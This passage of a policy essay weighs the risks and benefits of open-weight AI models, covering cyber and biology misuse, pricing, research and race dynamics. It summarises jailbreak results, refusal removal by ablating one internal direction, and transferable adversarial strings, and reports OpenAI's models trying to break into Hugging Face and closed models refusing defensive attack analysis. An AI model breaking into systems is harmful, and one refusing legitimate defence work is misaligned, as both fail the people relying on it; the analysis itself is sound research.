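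The wording of the tasks probably explains the difference. CAISI's 30 requests each stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. When CAISI asked GLM-5.2 to build exploits for ten flaws without stating such a purpose, the model never refused. A criminal can also leave the purpose out. Epoch's team described its Firefox work as a security exercise and got no refusals from any company that hosted GLM-5.3.

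Anthropic has also tested GLM-5.3's refusals. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison with Claude deserves caution because Anthropic sells a competing product and chose the techniques. The finding about GLM-5.3 fits what Epoch saw.

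Closed models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web reports that Far.ai, another non-profit, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many kinds of request in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can at least fix these weaknesses. For an open model, refusal rates measure only what a casual user encounters.

### Biology

There is less evidence on biology, and it is less informative about what people could do. SaferAI placed GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on biology tasks, and the model refused none of the tasks that had both peaceful and harmful uses. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so its test does not show how much they would help.

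Studies with human participants are more informative, because they can compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet. Kapoor and colleagues cite two from early 2024, one by Mouton and colleagues and one by Patwardhan and colleagues. Neither found that a language model significantly improved access to the information needed for a biological attack. Models have improved enormously since then, so these results are no longer reassuring about current ones. Kapoor and colleagues also argue that information may not be the main barrier, and this point has held up better. Someone planning an attack must also obtain materials and make them work in a laboratory, and it may be easier to stop them at those steps.

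The marginal risk of open models in biology is uncertain, and more tests like those SaferAI and CAISI ran will not settle it. Researchers would come much closer to settling it by giving novices a current open model with its refusals removed and observing what they could do in a laboratory with harmless substitutes.

### Sexual imagery and fraud

The harm is best documented for sexual imagery. Kapoor and colleagues point to several incidents in which people used open image models to make sexual pictures of others without their consent. People had already made such pictures with Photoshop, and by 2020 an earlier automated tool on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000. With open image models, users can now fine-tune a model to depict a particular person, and people with no skill can use the altered model once somebody shares it. Closed image services can block requests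 for such pictures, whereas users can easily bypass an open model's restrictions.

Kapoor and colleagues also cite a warning that computer-generated images of child sexual abuse could overwhelm the police, who would have to sort them from photographs of real children in need of rescue.

The models in these incidents generate images, and most are far smaller than a leading language model. They run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone and have been widely copied, so restricting new releases would do little about the ones already in use. Kapoor and colleagues think it more practical to act against models altered to make these pictures and against the sites that spread them. The incidents prove that open weights can cause serious harm that closed services would have hindered, but they provide little evidence about whether the next large language model will cause such harm.

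The evidence on fraud is mostly about what is possible. Language models can write fluent phishing emails, and other systems can imitate voices. Cases are hard to count because a victim can rarely tell which model produced a message, or whether one did. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, notes that tools for this kind of deception have been widely available for a few years without transforming how criminals operate.

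### Harm on record

Hackers are interested in open models. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) quotes a security consultant who had seen users of Russian-language forums discuss how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help with hacking. These discussions are evidence of intent, but there is much less public evidence of damage traced to a particular open model.

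Lambert, a researcher who generally defends open models, treated the release of GLM-5.3's weights as a test of the warnings. Several weeks afterward, he wrote that the model had reached the level of Mythos Preview, which people had described as a potential disaster in the wrong hands, and that little seemed to have changed. A run of critical flaws in widely used software, including the programming language PHP, then emerged, and some called it "Black October". By the end of that month, Lambert largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and was no longer sure that "fine" described what was coming.

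Black October does not settle how much extra misuse open weights cause. The Next Web reported that researchers had found the PHP flaws in audits that used models from OpenAI and Google. Finding and reporting many flaws is also different from exploiting them. SC Media UK reported attacks on a researcher's decoy servers by 26 October, but no mass exploitation.

Misuse of closed models is better documented. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and had broken into a few. In July 2026 OpenAI's own models tried to break into Hugging Face, according to The Decoder. Saxe concludes from the threat reports of Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft that AI has so far mostly helped attackers do things they already did, especially research on targets and deception.

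The count of known cases is biased towards closed models by an unknown amount, so it does not show that closed models cause more harm. Anthropic could describe the espionage campaign and close the accounts because it could see the requests. If the same group had run an open model on its own machines, no developer would have seen anything to report. Saxe, who wants wide access, thinks attackers are unlikely to rely heavily on closed models because the developers watch for them.

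### Does wide access help defenders more?

A better tool for finding software flaws helps both attackers, who exploit them, and defenders, who repair them. Saxe argues that defenders stand to gain more because they far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software, which they can check before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation by traditional means, so a better tool helps them less.

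Some of the evidence supports him. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them as severe. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, after gaining early access to Mythos Preview, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months. But both models were closed, and the Mythos result came from giving defenders a head start. That supports early access for defenders more than it supports open weights.

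Open models have helped defenders too. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, the company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Delangue has a commercial interest in the question because Hugging Face hosts open models, but the company's experience is still a real example. A defender with the weights can analyse an attack without sending confidential data to another company, and without a provider's filter mistaking the analysis for an attack.

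Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks Delangue overstates the benefit, because attackers adapt faster. A ransomware gang can change its methods in a week, which is faster than a hospital can. Slow repairs to open-source software support his view. Aspen Digital reports that Anthropic's scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects turned up 1,587 confirmed serious flaws. Anthropic had told the projects' maintainers about an estimated 530 of them, and the maintainers had repaired 75 by 22 May 2026. Several had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not design repairs fast enough.

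A better tool for finding flaws does little for a defender who already has more flaws than anyone can repair, but it does more for an attacker, who needs only one. Epoch's Firefox result adds to this problem, because publishing a repair can show attackers where to look. Ament and colleagues draw no conclusion about whether attackers or defenders benefit more overall, but they recommend keeping repairs private until they are ready to ship and then shipping them faster. That advice would be sound with or without restrictions on open models.

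This is also why the length of the lag matters. If closed models find most of the dangerous flaws first, and maintainers repair them before open models catch up, open weights add little to the risk. Four to seven months is enough time for Firefox, which now ships updates every week, but not for a hospital running old equipment. Even a few months of early access let Mozilla complete more than a year's worth of repairs, so I think Uren (2026) goes too far in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* by treating the progress of open models as a reason to stop arguing about who may use the closed ones.

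Most of the defensive benefits Saxe describes would come from making strong closed models widely available, with monitoring. He accepts that better open models would let attackers do more without being observed, and he supports releasing them mainly because he thinks it more dangerous for the West to depend on Chinese open models.

### Why biology may differ from software

A software company can fix a flaw once and send the fix to millions of machines within days, at almost no cost per copy. A vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and delivered to each person, and some people will refuse it. Finding a weakness also helps defenders more in software than in biology, because a programmer who finds a flaw usually knows what to change, while a biologist who learns how to make a virus spread more easily doesn't necessarily learn how to stop it.

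Attacking is harder in biology too. A hacker can try an exploit thousands of times on a private machine and see at once whether it works. Growing a pathogen takes equipment, materials and practical skill, and each attempt is slow. These obstacles lower the chance that a model's advice will lead to an attack, but they don't limit the damage if one succeeds, because an infectious disease can spread far beyond the people its maker meant to harm.

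A small increase in the chance of a biological attack could therefore matter more than a large increase in ordinary hacking, even though open models have shown the most ability in hacking. Limiting a model's abilities may also have fewer drawbacks in biology, where filtering the training data does little damage to the model's other uses. Removing hacking skills, by contrast, takes away abilities that programmers and defenders need.

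## What do open weights add to innovation, research and price competition?

Supporters of open weights say they lower prices, allow private hosting and adaptation to local needs, free users from dependence on a single supplier, help new companies form, and improve science, including research on AI safety. The evidence is strongest for lower prices, because anyone can look prices up. Estimates of how much the economy gains from those lower prices are much less reliable.

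### How rival hosts push prices down

Customers usually pay by the token to have a model answer their requests. If a model is closed, only its developer and any partners it chooses can sell this service. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, found two companies, OpenAI and Microsoft, selling access to GPT-5, and sixteen selling access to the open model DeepSeek-V3. Five services offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price, which suggests that Anthropic set it.

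The sixteen hosts of DeepSeek-V3 sold nearly the same product. If one charged much more than it spent on chips, electricity and staff, another could undercut it and still make a profit, and customers could switch hosts without changing models. Repeated undercutting pushes the price towards the cost of computing. Hosts don't have to recover the cost of training, which the developer has already paid, so a low price doesn't mean that the model was cheap to create.

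Nagle and Yue found that in summer 2025, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open models $0.23, weighted by use. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23). Competition may not fully explain this correlation, since small models are both cheap to run and easy to host.

ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 companies selling access to Kimi K3 as of 5 October 2026. Prices started at $0.652 per million tokens for input (the text a customer sends) and $9 for output (the text the model writes). The host with the cheapest input charged $13 for output and was available only 90.1% of the time. The host with the next cheapest input took almost a minute to start answering. Both ran the weights at reduced numerical precision, which saves computing power but can make answers worse. Hosts of the same weights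 therefore compete on quality as well as price, and a customer may not notice when quality drops.

### An open and a closed model compared

Kimi K3.1 Pro is close to the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the model matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model that was only 64 days old. Artificial Analysis, in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, scores it at 55 on an index of ten tests and lists its price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and cost twice as much, according to Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*. But OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which is also closed, cost the same as Kimi, so closed developers can match an open model's price.

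Moonshot set these prices at launch, before the weights were public, so rival hosts could not yet undercut it. Together AI, one such host, charges the same $2 and $10 (*Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro API*, 2026). The licence may partly explain this match. The licence for the earlier Kimi K3 requires hosting businesses with revenue above $20 million to make a separate agreement with Moonshot (Lambert, *Open Language Models*, 2026). If K3.1 Pro has similar terms, Moonshot can ask large hosts for a fee, and prices will stay above the cost of computing.

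The price per token can also be misleading, because some models use more tokens for the same work. Kimi K3.1 Pro generated 150 million tokens in Artificial Analysis's tests, while the median for comparable models was 87 million. A customer who pays half as much per token but uses nearly twice as many tokens saves very little.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that the price of the cheapest model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. Open weights account for only part of this fall, because chips and training methods also improved and closed developers compete with one another. In August 2026, however, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level, though its customers could move to another host.

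### Who uses open models

OpenRouter is a marketplace that passes developers' requests on to hundreds of models. Nagle and Yue found that closed models handled about 80% of its tokens and earned about 96% of the revenue between May and September 2025. By August 2026, according to Mozilla, eight of the top ten models by tokens handled there were open-weight, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* (Asplund, 2026) reports that Chinese open models' share of OpenRouter's traffic grew from a small fraction in March to more than half by July.

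But OpenRouter handled only about 1% of the market or less in 2025, and it attracts developers who like to switch between models. Its figures leave out companies that have signed contracts with Anthropic or OpenAI and those that run Qwen on their own machines.

Downloads are an even worse measure of value. Hugging Face (2026) reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from its site over the previous year, a larger share than American models. But a company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it, while an automated testing system may download the same model every day. Half of all downloads go to 200 models, out of more than two million. The median downloaded model in 2025 was also tiny, with 406 million parameters, while Kimi K3 has about 7,000 times as many. Total downloads are therefore a poor guide to demand for the large models that worry regulators.

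SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%, but trail closed models* describes a survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications, run with Mozilla in May 2026. Of these developers, 79% used open models, 71% used closed models, and half used both. But only 51% of those using open models had put them into production, meaning that real customers or staff relied on them, compared with 63% of those using closed models.

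The gap was widest at large companies, where 73% of developers using closed models had them in production. For open models, the figure stayed between 53% and 57% at companies of every size. The cost of computing and the work of deploying and maintaining a model drew more complaints than the models themselves, which few developers blamed. The company that makes a closed model does that work for its customers.

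### How much money open models save

Nagle and Yue also estimated how much customers could save by using open models more. For each week from June to August 2025, they took every closed model in use on OpenRouter and looked for an open model that was cheaper and scored higher on a benchmark. Where they found one, they calculated spending as if all the closed model's users had switched to it. They repeated this with four benchmarks and three ways of choosing among the open models that qualified. Spending would have fallen by 57% to 80%, with a median of about 71%.

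They then applied the median to the whole market. A survey by the investment firm Menlo Ventures implied that customers would spend $35.1 billion on API access to models in 2025, which gave a possible saving of $24.8 billion a year. Other estimates of the market's size gave possible savings of up to $48.3 billion.

Open models had already saved their users much less. Nagle and Yue calculated that if these users had to switch to the cheapest closed model of at least equal ability, they would pay an extra $350 million to $1.23 billion a year, at most a twentieth of the $24.8 billion.

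Many customers pay more for a model that scores lower. Some may not know about the alternatives. Others may have good reasons that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability, the trouble of rewriting instructions for a new model, or wanting a large supplier they can hold responsible if something goes wrong. Nagle and Yue could not separate these explanations. To the extent that customers have good reasons, they would gain less than the $24.8 billion by switching, because some of that spending buys something they want. Some could also save money by moving to a newer, cheaper closed model.

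The lower figure, by contrast, probably understates the saving. It is based on the assumption that closed models would cost the same without open rivals, but their developers would probably raise prices. It also leaves out fine-tuned models and models run on users' own machines. Both figures predate the rapid growth of Chinese models on OpenRouter in 2026, so the saving today is probably larger than $1.23 billion, but nobody has shown that it is close to $24.8 billion.

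### Why open-source software is an imperfect guide

A much larger number often comes up in this debate. In *The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), Hoffmann, Nagle and Zhou estimated that companies would have to spend 3.5 times as much on software if open-source software did not exist. Whitacre (2024), in *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"*, sets out how they got there:

1. Rewriting the most widely used open-source software once would cost $4.15 billion.
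2. If every company that uses a piece of this software had to write its own version, the total would be $8.8 trillion.
3. Companies already spend $3.4 trillion on software. Adding $8.8 trillion makes $12.2 trillion, about 3.5 times as much.

Whitacre objects to the second step because, if open-source software vanished, someone would rewrite it once and sell copies, so companies would not each have to rewrite it. An appendix to the study estimates the software's value in this case at $177 million, about 1/50,000 of the $8.8 trillion estimate. That looks too low, since it is less than the cost of writing the software once, but Whitacre is right that the larger estimate assumes a situation that would never occur.

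The second step would make even less sense for AI models, because hardly any company could afford to train its own leading model. Without open weights, most would buy a closed service, and Nagle and Yue's lower figure is an estimate of what that would cost them.

Users can also improve open-source software more directly than they can improve open-weight models. A programmer can read the code, find a mistake and send in a correction that every user gets. Nobody can read billions of weights this way, and although people can fine-tune a model, their changes rarely get added to the original. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, point out that users help the developer of an open model mostly indirectly, by creating data and applications that the developer can learn from when building its next model.

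Many of the people who produce these numbers have an interest in openness. The Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software, sponsored the study by Hoffmann and colleagues, and Nagle is affiliated with the foundation. Meta commissioned the research behind the Linux Foundation's *Open Source AI is Transforming the Economy* (2025). Mozilla campaigns for openness, and Hugging Face hosts open models. But the same sources also published some of the evidence least favorable to open models, including the small saving achieved so far and the low share of open models in production. Those findings deserve more trust than the headline totals because they go against their publishers' interests.

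### Adaptation, private hosting and choice of supplier

Hugging Face counts more than 113,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models. This shows that adapting the models is easy and popular, but not that all the results are useful, since about half of all models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. Individual cases, such as Thomson Reuters' retrained version of Qwen, are better evidence of usefulness.

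Mozilla gives examples from places that large AI companies have little reason to serve. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that provided them. Farmers in East Africa photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model that runs on their phone without a signal. A Swiss public consortium trained a language model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. These benefits are real and show the value of owning a model. But a rule limited to the largest commercial language models might not affect any of these projects, because the first two don't involve language models and the third was public.

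Private hosting matters most when data cannot leave a building or a country. Forty-seven countries restrict foreign processing of data for critical work, according to Mozilla. Running a model locally can also make it faster and more dependable. Brookings gives the example of a search and rescue drone, which needs quick answers and must keep working when its connection fails.

A second supplier can be valuable in an emergency. After Claude Opus and Fable refused much of the work of analysing the July 2026 attack on its systems, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2. A developer of closed models could solve this problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted model, but the defenders would have to arrange that access before an attack.

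A customer with many hosts to choose from still depends on the developer, because the customer will eventually want a better model. Activity around an open model on Hugging Face lasts about six weeks on average. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) argues that many people choose Chinese models partly because American companies publish weights too irregularly to plan around.

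### New companies

Open weights make it possible to sell access to another company's models without needing its permission. Together AI, Fireworks, Groq and Cerebras all do this. Other companies sell customisation. Thinking Machines, an American startup, chose only open-weight models for its product Tinker.

It is harder to tell how many new companies open weights have made possible. Many startups build software, such as coding tools, around a model, and can often use a closed one. Brookings argues that open weights lead to more of these products because anyone can tailor software to an open model. That is plausible, but Brookings does not try to count these products and acknowledges that companies developing open models attract far less investment than OpenAI and Anthropic.

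### Research that needed the weights

Open weights let scientists measure the activity inside a model's network, change it and see how the answers change. Scientists who use a closed model through an API can normally see only its output.

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models and found a single pattern of internal activity in each that controlled refusal. Removing the pattern stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. The result helps explain why trained refusals are fragile, but it also gives people a way to remove them that takes little compute.

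Open weights have also helped researchers find faults in closed models. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used the weights of open models to calculate strings of characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings often worked on closed models, including ChatGPT. The researchers could not have calculated these strings through an ordinary API. Testing whether safeguards survive fine-tuning also requires the weights, or a developer that lets outsiders fine-tune its model.

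Researchers need the training data as well as the weights to study how that data shapes a model, which is why O'Brien and colleagues trained their own models to test data filtering. Lambert lists several projects that publish weights, data and code together, including Pythia, a set of models of different sizes, and OLMo, which Lambert helped to build.

Much of this research used models well behind the best of their time, so similar work could continue if developers kept their most capable weights private. But some behaviour may appear only in stronger models, and outsiders could then study it only with the developer's help. Developers could let selected researchers examine closed weights on secure machines. This would avoid the risks of publishing them, but developers would decide who gets access and might exclude their harshest critics.

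### Why developers publish weights, and whether rules deter them

Training a leading model is expensive, and publishing the weights lets other companies sell access to it. Jamison and Yu tried to explain why developers publish them anyway, using data from Hugging Face and an economic model of developers' choices. They estimate that the short-term benefits of openness cover less than half of its costs. Developers seem to expect to recover the rest later, as other people build on their models and they use what they learn to make better ones.

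This finding depends heavily on Jamison and Yu's assumption that developers choose how open to be in order to maximise their own gains, so any benefit missing in the short term must appear in the long term. If a developer published weights because its government encouraged it, or because its managers misjudged the market, the method would still attribute the decision to expected future gains.

Developers also have commercial reasons not to publish model weights. Jamison and Yu cite a 2025 study by Habibi, which found that the incentive to publish may weaken as a model gets closer to the best available. The Manhattan Institute says that leading American labs keep even their older models closed partly because they fear distillation.

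Regulation might be another reason, but none of the economic studies above measures whether a compute threshold has reduced open releases. Brookings warns about losing the lead in open models but gives no data on releases to support this. California's SB 1047 cannot answer the question because it never became law. Baidu went from publishing nothing on Hugging Face in 2024 to more than 100 releases in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent increased theirs eight- or ninefold, but these Chinese companies' releases do not show what an American or European developer would have published under different rules.

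A good study would compare releases just above and just below a threshold, before and after it took effect. This would be difficult because few developers train models that large, and they change their plans for many other reasons. It is reasonable to predict that a threshold would deter open releases, but the effect has not yet been measured. If Jamison and Yu are right that openness loses money in the short term, even a modest legal cost might persuade a developer with little cash to keep its weights private. A developer that expects large gains later would probably pay the cost and release its weights anyway.

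## Can competition among developers set adequate safety standards?

Anyone who opposes a threshold needs another reason to expect developers to be careful. The usual reason is competition, and the argument rests on four premises:

1. Buyers want safe models.
2. They can tell which models are safe.
3. Developers whose models prove unsafe lose business.
4. Rules written early protect established companies from the rivals who would have kept them careful.

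The argument for relying on competition to set safety standards is fairly strong for harms that fall on the buyer but weak for harms to other people, such as the victims of a cyberattack or an epidemic.

### The July 2026 letter

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter that Microsoft posted, is the fullest recent statement of the case for competition. It had 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Mistral and Hugging Face, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, shared it on 24 July 2026. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*, OpenAI and Google soon added their names, and the list reached 77 within four days. Amazon signed later, but Anthropic has not.

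The signatories argue that open weights create rivalry among developers and among the companies that sell chips, cloud services and applications. They also argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". Many researchers can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards for it. The signatories therefore want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms".

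Some opponents of a ban on open-weight models concede that a developer loses control of its weights on release, and that altered copies are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use.

Most of this concerns scrutiny by researchers. The signatories do not claim that customers will abandon a careless developer. They ask the government to widen access to computing power and invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools. Anyone who wants no special rules must also defend the premises about buyers.

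### What buyers want and what they can find out

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) makes the best formal case for the market. In Tsoy's model, one developer supplies a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice. Each such accident loses the agency money or damages its reputation, and both the agency and the developer can pay for further training that makes accidents rarer.

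Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would maximise their combined profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. The developer may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every agency but the fees it charges them recover only part of that benefit.

An open-weight developer is probably in an even weaker position because it collects no fee from firms that run the weights themselves. But those firms can do their own safety training and have a reason to. Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors that hurt the firm using the language model, but explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

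Tsoy also finds that a legal minimum raises spending on safety, although a strict one can reduce profits enough to slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a simpler model, in which a weak minimum can leave the technology less safe than no minimum. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler treatment of costs and its lack of direct competition between the firms, but neither model is enough to establish what a real rule would do.

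Some buyers want fewer safeguards. Axios reports that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February 2026 after a dispute over whether it could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Hugging Face turned to an open model when closed ones refused to help it analyse an attack. Both customers had their reasons, but a developer guided only by sales would respond by refusing fewer requests.

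Buyers who want safety have trouble recognising it. Two respectable testers reached seemingly opposite conclusions about whether GLM-5.2 refuses hacking requests, and few purchasing departments could have worked out why. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on their safety practices, with the stated aim of putting pressure on their reputations. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) lists the July grades: Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Because the grades describe companies, they are of little help in judging a copy of a model that somebody else has fine-tuned.

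It is also unclear whether a bad grade hurts a developer's business. Anthropic has the best grade and charges premium prices, but its models are also among the most capable, and customers may be paying for that. Chinese open models had taken more than half of OpenRouter's traffic by the month DeepSeek received a failing grade, which suggests that OpenRouter's customers care more about price.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) gives a way to calculate how strong the penalty for skipping precautions must be. In its model, developers share a market in proportion to their speed. One that skips precautions works faster, but if customers find out, it sells nothing. If, for example, skipping precautions doubles a developer's speed, that developer takes two-thirds of the market from a careful rival instead of half. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and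 the chance of an accident, it does better by skipping them unless the chance of exposure is above one in four. For open weights that chance is probably low, because investigators can rarely trace a harm to a particular model.

### Harms and benefits to other people

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a system that makes sexual images of people without their consent. Neither the developer nor the user pays for the harm to the victims, so even a perfectly informed buyer has little reason to pay for protecting them.

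Open weights also benefit people who pay the developer nothing, such as researchers and the customers of rival hosts. An invented example shows how the two can pull a developer's decision in opposite directions. Suppose that two developers are each deciding whether to publish a model. All figures compare publishing with keeping the model closed:

| Illustrative figures, in $ million | Model A | Model B |
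|---|---|---|
| Developer's own gain or loss | +5 | −5 |
| Unpaid benefits to others | +40 | +40 |
| Expected harm to others | −100 | −20 |
| Total for everyone | −55 | +15 |
| What a developer that counts only its own gain will do | Publish | Keep closed |

Model A has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage, and model B has a 1% chance of causing $2 billion. Left alone, A's developer publishes it although it does more harm than good, and B's developer keeps it closed although the world would be better off if it were published.

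Real cases of both kinds probably exist. Jamison and Yu estimate that openness covers less than half its cost in the short term, which suggests that some developers are in B's position. A developer whose model is the first to make a dangerous ability freely available could be in A's. Neither the market argument nor a blanket restriction provides a way to tell the two cases apart.

The same gap weakens the incentive to take precautions. If A's developer could halve the risk by spending $15 million on tests, it would save other people an average of $50 million but receive none of that saving. The tests would also take time, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that developers who delay a release for more testing risk losing customers to less cautious competitors.

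### When developers race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled how far this pressure could go if the first developer to succeed won everything. Each of *n* teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

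A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. When *e* = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. The cut also adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

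*s* = μ/(*en*).

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*. More teams make it higher, because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by cutting safety. Knowing more about capabilities makes it higher too. With μ and *e* both set to 1, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
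| Their own capability only | 67% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

When developers compete, information about their own and their rivals' capabilities is dangerous because it lets them judge when cutting corners on safety would help them win. A leader that sees a rival close behind takes fewer safety precautions to stay ahead, and a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to catch up.

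Adding teams to the race makes a disaster less likely when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. With enmity *e* = 0.5 and the relative importance of capability μ = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. Lower enmity reduces the danger in every version of the model.

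The result assumes one decisive prize and leaves out customers, courts and second chances. It is therefore a poor guide to the market for ordinary chatbots, where several developers make money at once and buyers can switch. It fits better if developers believe that whoever first automates AI research will stay ahead. Many of their employees at least fear such a race. Willison (2026) reports in *Open letters about AI development* that 1,324 people at frontier AI companies signed a July petition asking the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development.

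Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models a race during the period in which AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins them all. When three labs race, each counts only a third of the danger its own speed adds, and they complete the period in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and lower the chance to 6%. Under Gan's main assumptions, two racing labs would face a 53% chance of catastrophe, and four or five would face an 81% chance.

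Gan took the 18 months and the 75% starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the labs' eagerness for the prize so that the model reproduced the assumed speed. These numbers are therefore not forecasts. With a starting risk of 25%, competition for the prize explains a smaller share of the gap between racing and coordination.

Gan finds that if every lab immediately published all its findings about capabilities, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of its own research. The labs would then slow to the pace the common rule would set, without anyone enforcing it. This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, but they studied what happens when teams learn who is ahead, and in Gan's scenario no lab can be.

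An open-weight release shows rivals how good a model is and gives them something to build on, but it need not reveal how the developer made it. Gan notes that delays, private research and foreign rivals would bring back part of the race. The leading developers keep their best models closed, so today's open releases fall far short of the openness that would remove the race.

Other models also allow for cooperation. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that splitting an industry among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed, but that commitments and mergers can help in some conditions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) studies two firms that continuously choose their speed. They race when the danger is low. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and going slowly are both stable, so the outcome can depend on what each firm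 expects of the other.

There is little evidence on how people behave in AI development races. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired up volunteers who repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback if they won or tied, up to a cap of 10%, 60% or 90%.

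Neither preregistered hypothesis held up. Players behaved no more safely with a 90% cap than with a 60% one, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In a later exploratory analysis, players were clearly more likely to choose the unsafe option after an opponent had done so. The effect in the title was weaker. Being ahead made players safer when both had just played safe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Players risked only their own winnings, so the experiment cannot show how companies treat dangers to the public.

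### Procurement, liability and insurance

Large customers can set conditions that small ones cannot. ComplexDiscovery recommends that companies ask what a model's licence permits, how capable the model is, what data it will handle, and who will patch and monitor it. They should also ask where the weights came from, because a model built by unauthorised distillation could expose its users to legal claims. A government or a bank that refused to buy without good answers would give hosts and developers a strong reason to provide them. These questions protect the customer, but a customer's conditions do not bind criminals who download the model without signing a contract.

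Liability can also make a company pay for harm to strangers. In the worked example, a developer that had to pay for all the harm would keep model A closed, since publishing it would cost the developer $95 million on average. But liability would also make the developer even less willing to publish model B, because its loss would grow from $5 million to $25 million, although society as a whole would gain $15 million. This happens because liability makes developers pay for the harm they do to others but does not pay them for the benefits.

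Liability also requires a court to find out which model contributed to the harm and who altered it. No company can pay more than it owns, so even a very large developer would have little reason to distinguish a disaster that would bankrupt it from one ten times worse. Liability fits the signatories' wish for protections based on demonstrated harm. Paying afterwards may be enough for a fraud, but it would not be enough for a pandemic.

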